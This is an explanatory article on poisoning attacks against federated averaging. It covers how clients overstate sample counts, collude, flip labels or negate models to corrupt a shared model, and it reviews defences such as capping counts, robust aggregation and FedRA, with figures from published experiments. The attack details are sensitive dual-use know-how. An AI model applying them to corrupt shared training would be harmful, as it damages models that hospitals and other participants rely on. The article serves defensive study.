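# Data poisoning in federated averaging: client weights and small local datasets

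## How federated averaging combines clients' data, and how data is poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that own it. A central server sends a model to the participants, called clients, who train it on their own data, and the server merges the results. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the standard rule for merging them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" and the FedAvg algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2017. They were thinking of phones, which hold typed text and photos that are useful for training but too private or too large to upload.

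Phone keyboards remain a prominent use of federated learning. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every production language model in Gboard, Google's keyboard, that trains on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single user's data leaves much trace in the model. Gboard also caps the size of each user's contribution, so it does not run textbook FedAvg. Organisations use federated learning too. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes networks run by the company Apheris. In one, hospitals train a model on their own premises and send the parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris combines them into a global model. In another, nine pharmaceutical companies jointly train models for structural biology. The announcement does not specify the averaging rule.

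### One round

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, split a round into five steps, which in FedAvg look like this:

1. The server picks a random set of clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those clients download the current global model, $w_t$.
3. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ samples by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are). It ends with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
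4. The server collects the results and may drop clients that are too slow.
5. The server averages the returned models, and the average becomes the new global model.

The average in the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $N$ is the total number of samples across the clients in the round. The fraction $n_k/N$ is the client's weight share. Since the shares add up to one, the server could equally well start from $w_t$ and add the weighted average of the local updates, a local update being the difference between the model a client returns and the one it received.

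Avent and colleagues estimate that training a model on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. The tutorial study *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, October 2026) still uses the same weighting by local sample count.

The server never sees the data, so it cannot count the samples. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, point out that in practice it will probably have to rely on the sample count $n_k$ that each client reports. A client could therefore report a false count, which the next section covers. The rest of this section assumes the reported counts are correct.

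### Why the weights are sample counts

Suppose the server could pool all the data. It would then minimise the average loss over all $N$ samples, $F(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i(w)$, where $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on sample $i$. Now sort that sum by client. The samples of client $k$ contribute $n_k$ times the client's own average loss, $F_k(w)$, so

$$F(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} F_k(w).$$

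The pooled loss is exactly the average of the clients' losses, weighted by the number of examples each client has. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even when the clients' datasets have nothing in common.

If clients A, B and C have 10, 30 and 60 samples, their weights are 10%, 30% and 60%, and every sample carries 1/100 of the total weight. If the server instead weighted the clients equally, each sample at A would carry 1/30 of the total and each sample at C 1/180, a sixfold difference due only to which client collected the sample.

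The identity concerns losses, whereas FedAvg averages models. The two line up perfectly in one special case. Let every client start from $w_t$ and take a single gradient step over its whole dataset with the same learning rate $\eta$, the number that sets the step's length. Client $k$ returns $w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and the server computes

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\nabla F_k(w_t) = w_t - \eta \nabla F(w_t).$$

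The first equality holds because the shares sum to one. The second follows from the pooled-loss identity, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The result is the same step that training on the pooled data of the clients that take part would produce. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FedSGD.

For example, suppose the model is a single number $w$, fitted to the data with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ on a sample $x$. A client's gradient is then $w$ minus the mean of its data. Suppose the means are 9 at A, 4 at B and −1 at C, $w$ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

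| Client | Samples | Weight share | Mean of its data | Model after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | 30 | 30% | 4 | 2.0 |
| C | 60 | 60% | −1 | −0.5 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.45 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.75, which is also half the pooled data's mean of 1.5. Equal weights would have given 2.0.

### Where the match with pooled training ends

Each round of federated training requires a slow upload, so FedAvg reduces the number of rounds by letting clients take many local steps between averages. In the 2016 experiments, a network was trained to read handwritten digits, with each client holding a random sample of them. FedSGD, which takes one step per round, needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy. FedAvg needed 18 rounds when clients made 20 passes over their local data per round, in batches of ten.

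Those clients had IID data, meaning that every local dataset came from the same distribution. Real clients mostly have non-IID data, whose distribution differs between clients, as when one hospital treats mainly children and another mainly the elderly. McMahan and colleagues simulated an extreme case by giving most clients only two of the ten digits. FedSGD then took 483 rounds and the 20-pass setting took 173, a much smaller gain than with IID data, and some settings in between did worse than FedSGD.

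The algebra above no longer holds when clients take several local steps. After the first step, each client computes gradients at its own model, which has already changed to fit its own data, and a weighted average of gradients from different points is generally not the pooled gradient at any point. Averaging the parameters of neural networks can also produce a poor model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting network performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either network, which is why it matters that every FedAvg round begins from one shared model.

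Unequal numbers of steps do more lasting harm. If every client makes the same number of passes in batches of the same size, a client with more samples takes more steps. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that FedAvg then converges to the minimum of a different loss, which weights each client by its weight share times its number of steps. With one pass in batches of ten, A takes one step, B three and C six. The products are 0.1, 0.9 and 3.6, so the effective shares are about 2%, 20% and 78%. In the toy problem, with a small learning rate, the model ends up near 0.2, whereas pooled training would reach 1.5.

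So a large client has more influence for two reasons: its update gets more weight, and it takes more local steps. The effect of the extra steps is limited, because a client that has reached the minimum of its own loss can't reduce it further. At the learning rate of 0.5, C almost reaches its minimum in six steps, and its effective share is closer to 65%. Wang and colleagues proposed a correction, FedNova, that divides each local update by the client's number of steps before averaging.

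With adaptive optimisers, federated averaging no longer matches training on the pooled data, even for a single step. Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step has roughly the same length whether the gradient is large or small. In the toy problem, A and B would each move up by 0.5 and C would move down by 0.5. Their weighted average is −0.1, while Adam on the pooled data would move up by 0.5. The shared model would therefore move in the wrong direction even though every client is honest.

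### Two sizes of federation

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings, and the difference matters to an attacker. A cross-device federation consists of thousands or more personal devices, such as the phones that run Gboard. Each device will probably take part in a given training task only once. A cross-silo federation consists of up to about a hundred organisations, such as the nine pharmaceutical companies in the Apheris network, and most of them take part in every round.

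In a round of 1,000 phones with equal datasets, each phone has 0.1% of the total weight. Nine companies with equal datasets would each have about 11% in every round. A single malicious client may be insignificant among the phones, but Avent and colleagues judge that one could have "enormous impact" among the companies.

### Ways to poison a federation

Poisoning means interfering with training, through either a client's data or its update, so that the finished model misbehaves. Data poisoning corrupts the client's training data while its software runs as intended. For example, someone at a hospital might alter diagnoses in the records, and the hospital would then train on them without knowing. Model poisoning alters the local update, which requires control of the client's software. For example, a tampered app might train normally and then reverse the sign of the update before sending it.

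Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because an attacker who writes the update directly can send any update that corrupted data would produce. In 2019 Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal statement of this. They also argued against dismissing data poisoning, since far more clients may be able to corrupt their data than to rewrite their software, especially among phones.

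Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The attacker changes the labels but not the inputs, for example by marking pictures of cats as dogs. This requires no knowledge of the model.

Attacks also differ in purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower accuracy on every kind of input. Portnoy and colleagues reuse an attack on digit classifiers from *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), in which malicious clients replace each label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 3 is labeled 6 and no digit keeps its correct label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this kind of attack availability poisoning because it makes the model unusable, and notes that ordinary accuracy monitoring will usually reveal it.

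In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's output for chosen classes or inputs and leave its other outputs intact. For example, an attacker might want a digit classifier to read 7s as 1s but every other digit correctly. The classifier's overall accuracy might still look acceptable. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output.

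A backdoor is targeted poisoning with a trigger. In Avent and colleagues' example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them as birds. The model learns to connect the mark with birds, so the attacker can later add the mark to a picture of a green car to have it classified as a bird.

In the simplest case, where each client takes one local step per round, FedAvg's server step equals a step on the pooled data. Poisoned samples therefore have the same effect as they would in a pooled dataset. For example, 60 corrupted samples have the same effect whether one client holds them all or they are split among six.

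The damage depends heavily on which client the attacker compromises. In the toy problem, shifting client A's mean by 10 creates an error of 0.5 in the global model after one step, while the same shift at client C creates an error of 3. With equal weights, the error would be about 1.7 in either case. Compared with equal weighting, weighting by sample count therefore reduces the effect of poisoning a small client and increases the effect of poisoning a large one.

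### Replacing the average

Averaging does not limit how much one client can change the result. Yin and colleagues studied two replacements designed to handle Byzantine clients, meaning clients that may send the server anything. Each replacement works on one coordinate (one model parameter) at a time.

Suppose five clients send the values 1, 2, 3, 7 and 87 for some parameter, and the 87 is malicious. The mean is 20, far from anything an honest client sent. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value, 3. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. With a fraction of one fifth, it drops the 1 and the 87 and averages 2, 3 and 7 to get 4. If the attacker replaces the 87 with a million, the mean rises above 200,000, but the median and the trimmed mean don't change.

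Both the trimmed mean and the median fail if enough clients are malicious. If a second client turns malicious and the values become 1, 2, 3, 1,000 and 1,000, the trimmed mean still drops only one value at the top, so it rises to 335. The median stays at 3, but it would rise to 1,000 if a third client turned malicious and also sent 1,000.

Yin and colleagues also worked out how much protection any such rule can offer. They assumed $m$ clients with $n$ samples each, all from the same distribution, and a fraction $\alpha$ of malicious clients. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

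$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors, and the trimmed mean achieves this. The median does too, provided that $n$ is at least of the order of $m$. The malicious clients account for $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, and recruiting more clients does nothing to shrink that term as long as the same fraction is malicious. Larger local datasets do shrink it. Cut every client's dataset to a quarter and the term doubles, so small local datasets are a weakness even under the best possible rule.

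Real federations rarely meet those assumptions, since client data are non-IID and datasets vary in size. In the basic form above, neither rule uses sample counts, so A's ten samples carry the same weight as C's sixty. Neither rule can distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. The 87 might have come from the only hospital in the network that treats a rare disease, and the median would still have discarded it.

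## One client that overstates its sample count

FedAvg weights each client by the sample count that the client reports, so a client can gain weight by reporting more samples than it has. The harm depends on the attacker's share of the total weight and on how far its update is from the other clients' updates.

### The influence formula

Suppose the poisoned clients in a round together hold weight share $W$. Let $\bar u_P$ be the weighted mean of their local updates and $\bar u_H$ the weighted mean of the honest clients' updates. The server then changes the global model by

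$$W\bar u_P + (1-W)\,\bar u_H = \bar u_H + W(\bar u_P - \bar u_H).$$

The first term on the right, $\bar u_H$, is the update that the honest clients would have produced on their own. The poisoned clients therefore move the global model by $W(\bar u_P - \bar u_H)$, their weight share times the difference between their mean update and the honest mean. This holds for any number of local steps, because it describes only the averaging. It covers only a single round, and in the next round the honest clients start from the displaced model and may pull it part of the way back.

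In the earlier toy federation, clients A, B and C hold 10, 30 and 60 samples. The model starts at 0, B sends an update of 2 and C sends −0.5, so their weighted mean is 0.33. If A is malicious and sends 10, it shifts the model from that mean by 0.1 × (10 − 0.33), or about 0.97. If A also declares 910 samples instead of 10, its weight share rises to 91%, and the same update shifts the model by about 8.8.

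An attacker who controls the client's software could do the same damage to a plain average while reporting the true count, by sending an update of about 88. But an update that large is easy to spot among values near 1, and it would have little effect on a median. An attacker who overstates the count can do the damage with a moderate update.

A false count is harmless if A's update matches the honest mean. The difference in the formula is then zero, so the averaged model is the same whatever count A declares.

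### When weighting amplifies a client

FedAvg gives client $k$ a weight share of $n_k/N$. With equal weights, each of $K$ clients would get $1/K$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{n_k/N}{1/K} = \frac{n_k}{N/K},$$

the client's sample count divided by the average count. For a given update, weighting by sample count multiplies a lone poisoned client's weight by this factor. It amplifies a client with more samples than average and dampens a client with fewer. In the toy federation the average count is 33.3, so the factors are 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.8 for C.

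The factors always average exactly one across the clients, so an attacker who compromises clients at random gains nothing, on average, from the weighting. An attacker can gain by choosing a large client or by overstating a client's sample count. A client's factor can approach $K$, the number of clients, when its declared count far exceeds all the others combined.

Equal weighting removes the reason to lie about counts, but it favours small clients, so an attacker can gain weight by splitting its data among several clients. Suppose C's owner registers six clients with ten samples each instead of one client with sixty. Under FedAvg with honest counts, the six together still hold 60% of the weight. With equal weights, the owner's share rises from one third to six eighths, or 75%. The attacker needs many fake clients but hardly any data. Nine pharmaceutical companies that know one another can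 prevent this by controlling who joins, but that is much harder in an open federation of phones.

### Declaring 10 million samples

If the honest clients have $H$ samples in total and one attacker declares $d$, the attacker's weight share is $d/(H+d)$. Declaring as many samples as everyone else combined gives the attacker half the weight, and declaring 99 times as many gives 99%.

Little prevents a client from overstating its sample count. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server has neither the authority nor an effective means to check the count.

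Portnoy and colleagues tested what happens when a client overstates its sample count. Their paper first appeared in 2020, and *Applied Sciences* published the final version in 2022. Most earlier work on malicious clients either ignored differences in dataset size or assumed that the server knew the true counts.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, a small recurrent network learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, with each speaker in the plays as one client. In the second, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Its 60,000 training images were divided among 100 clients, with client sizes drawn from a heavily skewed distribution, so that most clients held few images and a handful held thousands.

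In one version of each attack, a single attacker declared 10 million samples. In the other, 10% of the clients were malicious and declared 1 million each. On MNIST, declaring 10 million samples against at most 60,000 real ones gives the single attacker 99.4% of the weight. Equal weighting among 100 clients would give it 1%, so the false count multiplies its weight by about 99, close to the maximum of 100. Ten attackers declaring 1 million each reach the same total.

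The attackers used one of two methods. The first was the $9-y$ label attack described earlier, which Portnoy and colleagues used only on MNIST. A model that learned those labels perfectly would get every digit wrong, which is worse than the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

The second attack was model negation, a form of model poisoning in which the attacker returns the global model with every sign reversed. If the honest clients return models close to the $w$ they received, the average is roughly $(1-2W)w$. With a weight share $W$ of 10%, the average is $0.8w$, so the attack shrinks the model towards zero. At 99.4% it is about $-0.99w$, so the global model is almost exactly negated in every round.

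The server combined the models with the plain mean, the coordinate-wise median or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. When it accepted the sample counts that clients declared, accuracy quickly collapsed under all three rules, even with one attacker. Portnoy and colleagues report that accuracy fell below that of a random classifier.

### Why weighted robust rules fail too

Once a client holds more than half the total weight, the weighted median is always that client's value. A weighted median sorts the values and adds up the clients' weights in that order until the sum reaches half the total. Suppose four honest clients send the values 1, 2, 3 and 7 and declare 100 samples each, while a malicious client sends 87 and declares 500. The total weight is 900, and the four honest values account for only 400, so the weighted median is 87. The unweighted median would stay at 3 however far the malicious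 client raised its value.

A weighted trimmed mean that cuts 10% of the total weight from each end can do even worse. If the attacker holds 99.4% of the weight, the honest clients together hold only 0.6%, so trimming removes all of their values and leaves only the attacker's.

Proofs about robust aggregation rules usually assume a limit on the fraction of clients that are malicious. When the rule weights clients by sample count, the limit must apply to the fraction of total weight that malicious clients hold, and a server that accepts whatever counts it receives has no such limit.

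### Capping the counts

Portnoy and colleagues' remedy is to cap the counts before using them. The server picks a number $U$ and treats any count above $U$ as $U$. To choose $U$, it needs two other numbers:

- $\alpha$ is the largest fraction of clients that the server's operator thinks could be malicious.
- $\alpha^*$ is the largest share of the weight that those clients may hold, which depends on the aggregation rule. For a weighted median it must be below one half.

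The server cannot identify the malicious clients, so it chooses $U$ for the worst case, in which they have the largest counts. It uses the highest $U$ at which the fraction $\alpha$ of clients with the largest counts holds at most $\alpha^*$ of the total weight.

Suppose ten clients declare 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 110, 600 and 9,000 samples. The total is 10,000, and the largest client holds 90% of it. Let $\alpha$ be 10%, which here means one client, and let $\alpha^*$ be 50%, the values in the experiments. The other nine clients have 1,000 samples between them. With a cap of $U$, the largest client's share is

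$$\frac{U}{1{,}000+U},$$

which reaches 50% at $U = 1{,}000$. The cap lowers the 9,000 to 1,000 and leaves the other counts alone, and the largest client's share falls from 90% to 50%. (Since the median needs the malicious share to stay strictly below half, a careful operator would set $\alpha^*$ slightly lower.)

If the largest client had declared 10 million samples instead of 9,000, the cap would still be 1,000, so the larger overstatement would give it no extra weight. Portnoy and colleagues also show that no other adjustment that meets the same limit changes the counts by less in total. For very large federations, they prove that the server can check a cap on a random sample of the counts and still meet the limit with high probability.

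The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. For the same ten clients, with $\alpha^*$ at 50%, the caps are:

| Fraction of clients that may be malicious ($\alpha$) | Cap | Largest client's weight share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 200 | 25% |
| 30% | 96 | 17% |
| 40% | 50 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 10% |

By the last row, every client has the same weight regardless of its sample count. If the operator has no good estimate of $\alpha$, Portnoy and colleagues suggest plotting the cap against $\alpha$ and choosing a point on the curve.

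Guessing $\alpha$ too low can remove the protection altogether. Suppose $\alpha$ is still 10%, but the two largest clients are both malicious and declare 10 million samples each, against 400 in total for the other eight. Each malicious client then holds just under 50% of the weight. The largest single client is within the limit, so the rule imposes no cap, and the two together hold more than 99.99%. With $\alpha$ at 20%, the cap would be 200 samples and the pair would hold half the weight. Because the method counts clients, it depends on the server's control over who can register as one. It also does not detect false counts that stay below the cap, which a colluding group could exploit.

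### What a cap costs when nobody attacks

The client that reports 9,000 samples might be honest, such as a large university hospital in a federation of small clinics. The cap would then give each of its samples one ninth of the weight of a sample elsewhere, and the global model would fit the hospital's patients less well than a model trained on the pooled data would.

In Portnoy and colleagues' experiments without attackers, training with capped counts performed about as well as training with the full counts. Ignoring the counts altogether reduced accuracy, most of all with median aggregation. When client sizes are very uneven, the median client is usually a small one, and the unweighted median can be far from the weighted mean that FedAvg computes.

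When the cap was combined with the median or the trimmed mean, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, even with 10% of the clients malicious. The cap protected the plain mean less well. With 10% attackers, the plain mean could do worse with capped counts than with no counts because, by the influence formula, the cap allows attackers up to half the weight, whereas equal weighting would limit them to 10%.

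The tasks were deliberately simple, and the clients held very different amounts of data, which is when sample counts matter most. Portnoy and colleagues note that a server can reasonably ignore the counts if clients hold similar amounts of data. The amplification factors are then all close to one, so the server loses little accuracy by ignoring the counts, and an overstated count has no effect.

A capped client can still train on all its data, and Portnoy and colleagues observe that this works better in practice than making it leave some out. A large honest client also keeps part of its extra influence this way, because it still takes more local steps. Capping may also speed up training a little. The workshop version of their paper (2021) cites an analysis of FedAvg in which the guaranteed training speed falls as the ratio between the largest and smallest client grows.

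### Smaller lies, and weights without counts

A server could catch a count as extreme as 10 million with a simple upper limit. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, tested a smaller overstatement. They simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, with ten taking part in each round, and had one client declare three times its real count. If the ten had datasets of equal size, this would raise that client's share of the weight from 10% to 25%.

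On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg's accuracy fell by 2.58%. Three other federated algorithms that use the same weights lost between 3.2% and 3.79%. The client that overstated its sample count had not poisoned its data. The loss came from giving too much weight to a dataset that differed from the rest, as the influence formula would predict.

Wu and colleagues propose estimating a client's sample count from its update. A client that trains with a known learning rate and batch size takes a number of steps proportional to its sample count. Dividing the total change in the model by the learning rate and the average gradient gives roughly the number of steps, and multiplying that by the batch size gives the number of samples. Because gradients from different steps point in different directions and partly cancel, a small extra network on the client predicts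 a correction factor. The server compares this factor with the expected values it has learned.

In the reported tests, accuracy with one dishonest client stayed nearly the same as with honest counts. The method makes it harder for a client to keep a false count consistent with its average gradient and correction factor, but the client also computes both of those and sends them to the server.

FedLAW, the method proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), does not use sample counts. All clients start with equal weights, and the server adjusts the weights during training. In one test on MNIST with 200 highly non-IID clients, 40% of them malicious, the average weight of a malicious client fell from 0.5% to below 0.01% after roughly 22 rounds.

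FedLAW relies on self-reported losses, which clients can understate to look more useful. When malicious clients understated theirs by up to one standard deviation of the honest losses, their weights still collapsed, but about six rounds later. The test excluded larger understatements on the grounds that a simple statistical filter would catch them. This is an advantage over FedAvg, where a client always gains more weight by overstating its sample count further.

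### What current software checks

Three widely available federated learning frameworks use the weight that each client reports, and their standard averaging code and documentation describe no check that it is correct.

In Flower, an open-source framework, the server weights each model by a value named "num-examples", according to the reference page for Flower's *FedAvg*. The client's own code sets this value. In Flower's tutorial *Communicate custom Messages*, the client measures the length of its training dataset and sends the result with the model. Someone who can alter only the data could therefore raise the count by adding records.

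Flower checks the replies before averaging them. According to the help page Flower's *[200] SERVERAPP_STRATEGY_PRECONDITION_UNMET*, each reply must contain the expected records, the names in the records must match across clients, and the value used for weighting must be present. A reply that declares 10 million examples meets all these conditions.

The NVIDIA FLARE framework weights each client by its number of local training steps instead of its number of samples. The server code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.base_fedavg* (2023) reads this number from the client's reply and uses a weight of 1 if the client sends none. Before averaging, it checks only that no client has returned an empty model. The averaging code, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.aggregators.weighted_aggregation_helper* (2025), multiplies each model by the reported weight with no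 upper limit. If clients use the same batch size and number of passes over their data, steps are roughly proportional to samples. But a client can also gain weight without reporting anything false if it takes more steps by using smaller batches or more passes.

TensorFlow Federated, which Portnoy and colleagues used for their Shakespeare experiments, weights clients by number of examples by default (TensorFlow, *tff.learning.algorithms.build_weighted_fed_avg*). Its built-in alternative is uniform weighting (TensorFlow, *tff.learning.ClientWeighting*). FL4Health, a library from Canada's Vector Institute, adds the same choice to Flower's averaging (Vector Institute, *Source code for fl4health.strategies.basic_fedavg*).

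A server that switches to a robust rule may still use the declared counts. The trimmed mean in Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedtrimmedavg* (2025) combines the models without them, so a false count does not affect the combined model. Multi-Krum scores each client's model by its distance to the most similar models from other clients and keeps the models with the lowest scores. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) selects models without the counts but then weights the selected models by declared count when it averages them. If the server keeps more than one model, an attacker can still dominate the average with a false count, provided its model is similar enough to the honest ones to be selected.

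The standard FedAvg code in Flower and NVIDIA FLARE does not include a cap, but an operator can add one by replacing the averaging step with custom code.

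## Colluding clients that overstate within a plausible range

A lone attacker in a federation of 100 clients has to declare as many samples as the other 99 combined to get half the weight. Ten colluding clients can reach half with much smaller overstatements each, because their weight shares add up. The influence formula contains only the poisoned clients' combined share $W$ and their mean update. If the colluders all send the same update, ten clients declaring 900 samples each have the same influence as one declaring 9,000.

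Suppose a fraction $f$ of the clients collude, and each declares $\lambda$ times the average honest count. Their combined share is

$$W = \frac{f\lambda}{f\lambda + 1 - f},$$

which reaches one half at $\lambda = (1-f)/f$. A single client among 100 must declare 99 times the average, ten clients must each declare nine times the average, and twenty only four times. If honest clients average 16 samples, the ten colluders need 144 each.

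Whether a count of 144 looks odd depends on how much the honest counts vary. It would stand out among phones that all hold between 10 and 20 samples, but not in a federation where most clients hold very little and a few hold thousands.

### A tenth of the clients collude

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, tested collusion in long-tailed federations of about 3,000 clients. In one, 3,115 clients split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Clients held 16 images on average, and the largest held 8,933. The distribution they used implies that most clients held one or two images.

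The attacker controlled a tenth of the clients and flipped the labels of their data. The colluders pooled their true sample counts and all declared the mean plus the same multiple of the standard deviation. In each round the server drew 50 clients, averaged their updates with FedAvg's weights and passed the average to the adaptive optimiser Adam, a combination called FedAdam.

The table gives the final accuracy in per cent. The declared counts and weight shares are estimates for CIFAR-10, based on the assumption that the colluders' dataset sizes had the same mean (16) and standard deviation (200) as those of the whole federation.

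| Multiple | Declared count | Colluders' weight share | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10% | 56.95 | 50.70 | 98.68 | 98.67 |
| 1 | 216 | 60% | 38.60 | 34.62 | 97.77 | 97.55 |
| 2 | 416 | 74% | 31.32 | 29.33 | 97.05 | 96.78 |
| 5 | 1,017 | 88% | 19.35 | 17.06 | 94.42 | 93.42 |
| 10 | 2,017 | 93% | 15.02 | 14.20 | 90.38 | 87.58 |

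Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so at the highest multiple the model had learned very little. Yet every false count was smaller than the largest honest one, so a server that rejected only counts above that maximum would have accepted them all.

The attack did much less damage on MNIST. If the estimated shares are roughly right, the colluders held most of the weight in a typical round, yet the model still classified about nine in ten digits correctly. So holding most of the weight does not by itself determine how much accuracy falls. The influence formula shows how far the colluders move the model in one round, but the effect on accuracy depends on the task. Handwritten digits are probably easy enough to classify that the model can tolerate large shifts. On a third dataset, of news articles in 18 classes, accuracy in the IID test fell from 67.03% to 59.01%.

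### Trusting the counts, ignoring them, or checking them against the updates

A server can trust the declared counts, ignore them, or judge each count together with the update that came with it. Yi and colleagues compared rules of all three kinds. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for IID data under label flipping, in per cent:

| Treatment of counts | Rule | Multiple 0 | Multiple 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
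| Trust | FedAvg weights | 56.95 | 15.02 |
| Trust | Weighted geometric median | 62.19 | 29.34 |
| Ignore | Krum | 51.42 | 51.42 |
| Ignore | Coordinate-wise median | 27.85 | 27.85 |
| Cap | Weighted trimmed mean | 47.45 | 45.57 |
| Judge with the update | FedRA | 60.44 | 62.37 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It resists outliers well when the weights are accurate, and it had the best result in the table at multiple 0. But this version multiplies each distance by the declared count, so a group that declares enough samples can pull the median towards its own updates.

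Aggregation rules that ignore the reported counts make false counts useless, but the accuracy they lose varies widely. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, was the best of these rules on CIFAR-10 and still finished about 11 points below FedRA. The coordinate-wise median did far worse, probably because the typical client in this federation has almost no data and sends a very noisy update. On MNIST the best was Multi-Krum, at 98.77%, about half a point below FedRA. The best rule differed between the two datasets, and an operator has to choose one before knowing which will do best.

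Portnoy and colleagues proposed capping the counts. This kept accuracy stable but fairly low, and Yi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to the cap's effect on large honest clients.

### How FedRA scores a client

FedRA, the method that Yi and colleagues propose, relies on a fact about averages. An update computed from many samples contains less random noise than one computed from few. If two honest clients hold $q_i$ and $q_j$ samples from the same distribution, the expected distance between their updates is at most proportional to

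$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{q_i}+\frac{1}{q_j}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_i+q_j}{q_i q_j}}.$$

This limit is a tenth as large for two clients with 1,600 samples each as for two clients with 16 each. A client that declares a large dataset should therefore send an update close to those of other large clients. If it doesn't, its count or update is wrong, or its data are unusual.

In each round, the server takes these steps:

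1. For every pair of clients, it adds up the absolute differences between their updates, parameter by parameter, and multiplies the total by $\sqrt{q_i q_j/(q_i+q_j)}$. Between honest clients this cancels the effect of dataset size.
2. For each client, it adds up the smallest of these adjusted distances. With 50 clients in the round and five of them expected to be malicious, it adds up 43 and ignores the other six.
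3. It multiplies the sum by $q_i^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ was 0.1 in the experiments. This is a small extra penalty on large declared counts.
4. It drops the clients with the highest scores (six of the 50 in this case) and averages the rest, using their declared counts as weights.

A colluder that has 16 samples but declares 2,017 gets a multiplier of 4.0 in the first step and 2.1 in the third, compared with 2.8 and 1.3 for an honest client with 16 samples. The same update therefore gets a score about 2.3 times as high. A larger false count would give the colluder more weight if it stayed in the average, but it also makes the server more likely to remove the colluder. FedRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly as the colluders exaggerated more.

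In a real federation, the number of colluders varies from round to round. With 50 clients drawn from a population that is one tenth malicious, it would usually be between three and seven. When the number varies, FedRA sorts the scores and tries each possible dividing line between honest and malicious clients. It picks the line at which two bell curves, one for each group, best fit the scores, taking into account how likely the server was to draw that many colluders. With this method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 61% and 64% at every multiple. The server needed an estimate of how many clients in the whole federation were malicious, and in the experiments that estimate was exactly right.

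Yi and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the selected updates, and this limit does not depend on the false counts. However, the experiments mostly did not meet the proof's conditions. The proof sets $\gamma$ to 0.5 and assumes IID data. With five colluders among 50 clients, it also requires each false count to be smaller than the total held by all but the two largest honest clients in the round. On CIFAR-10, 45 honest clients together hold about 720 samples on average, so a false count of 2,017 violates this last condition in a typical round. The theorem therefore does not guarantee FedRA's success at the higher multiples, which is an experimental finding.

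### Honest clients that FedRA excludes

FedRA does less well against label flipping when the data are non-IID. Yi and colleagues tested federations in which most clients held a single class. On CIFAR-10, FedRA's accuracy ranged from 44.29% to 49.69%, compared with 49.88% for Multi-Krum, which ignores the counts when it selects clients. On MNIST, FedRA stayed near 95%, compared with 98.49% for Multi-Krum. FedAdam with no defence also did better than FedRA on MNIST until the multiple reached 5. FedRA beat the best rule that ignores the counts only on the news articles, by about four points.

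Yi and colleagues suggest a reason. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of ships. Suppose one honest client holds 3,000 of them and nothing else. Few other clients hold any of the remaining 2,000, so this client's update is far from nearly all the others. Its large count multiplies that distance, so FedRA gives it a high score for the same reason it gives a colluder a high score. If the server drops the client, the model loses most of its ship images for that round.

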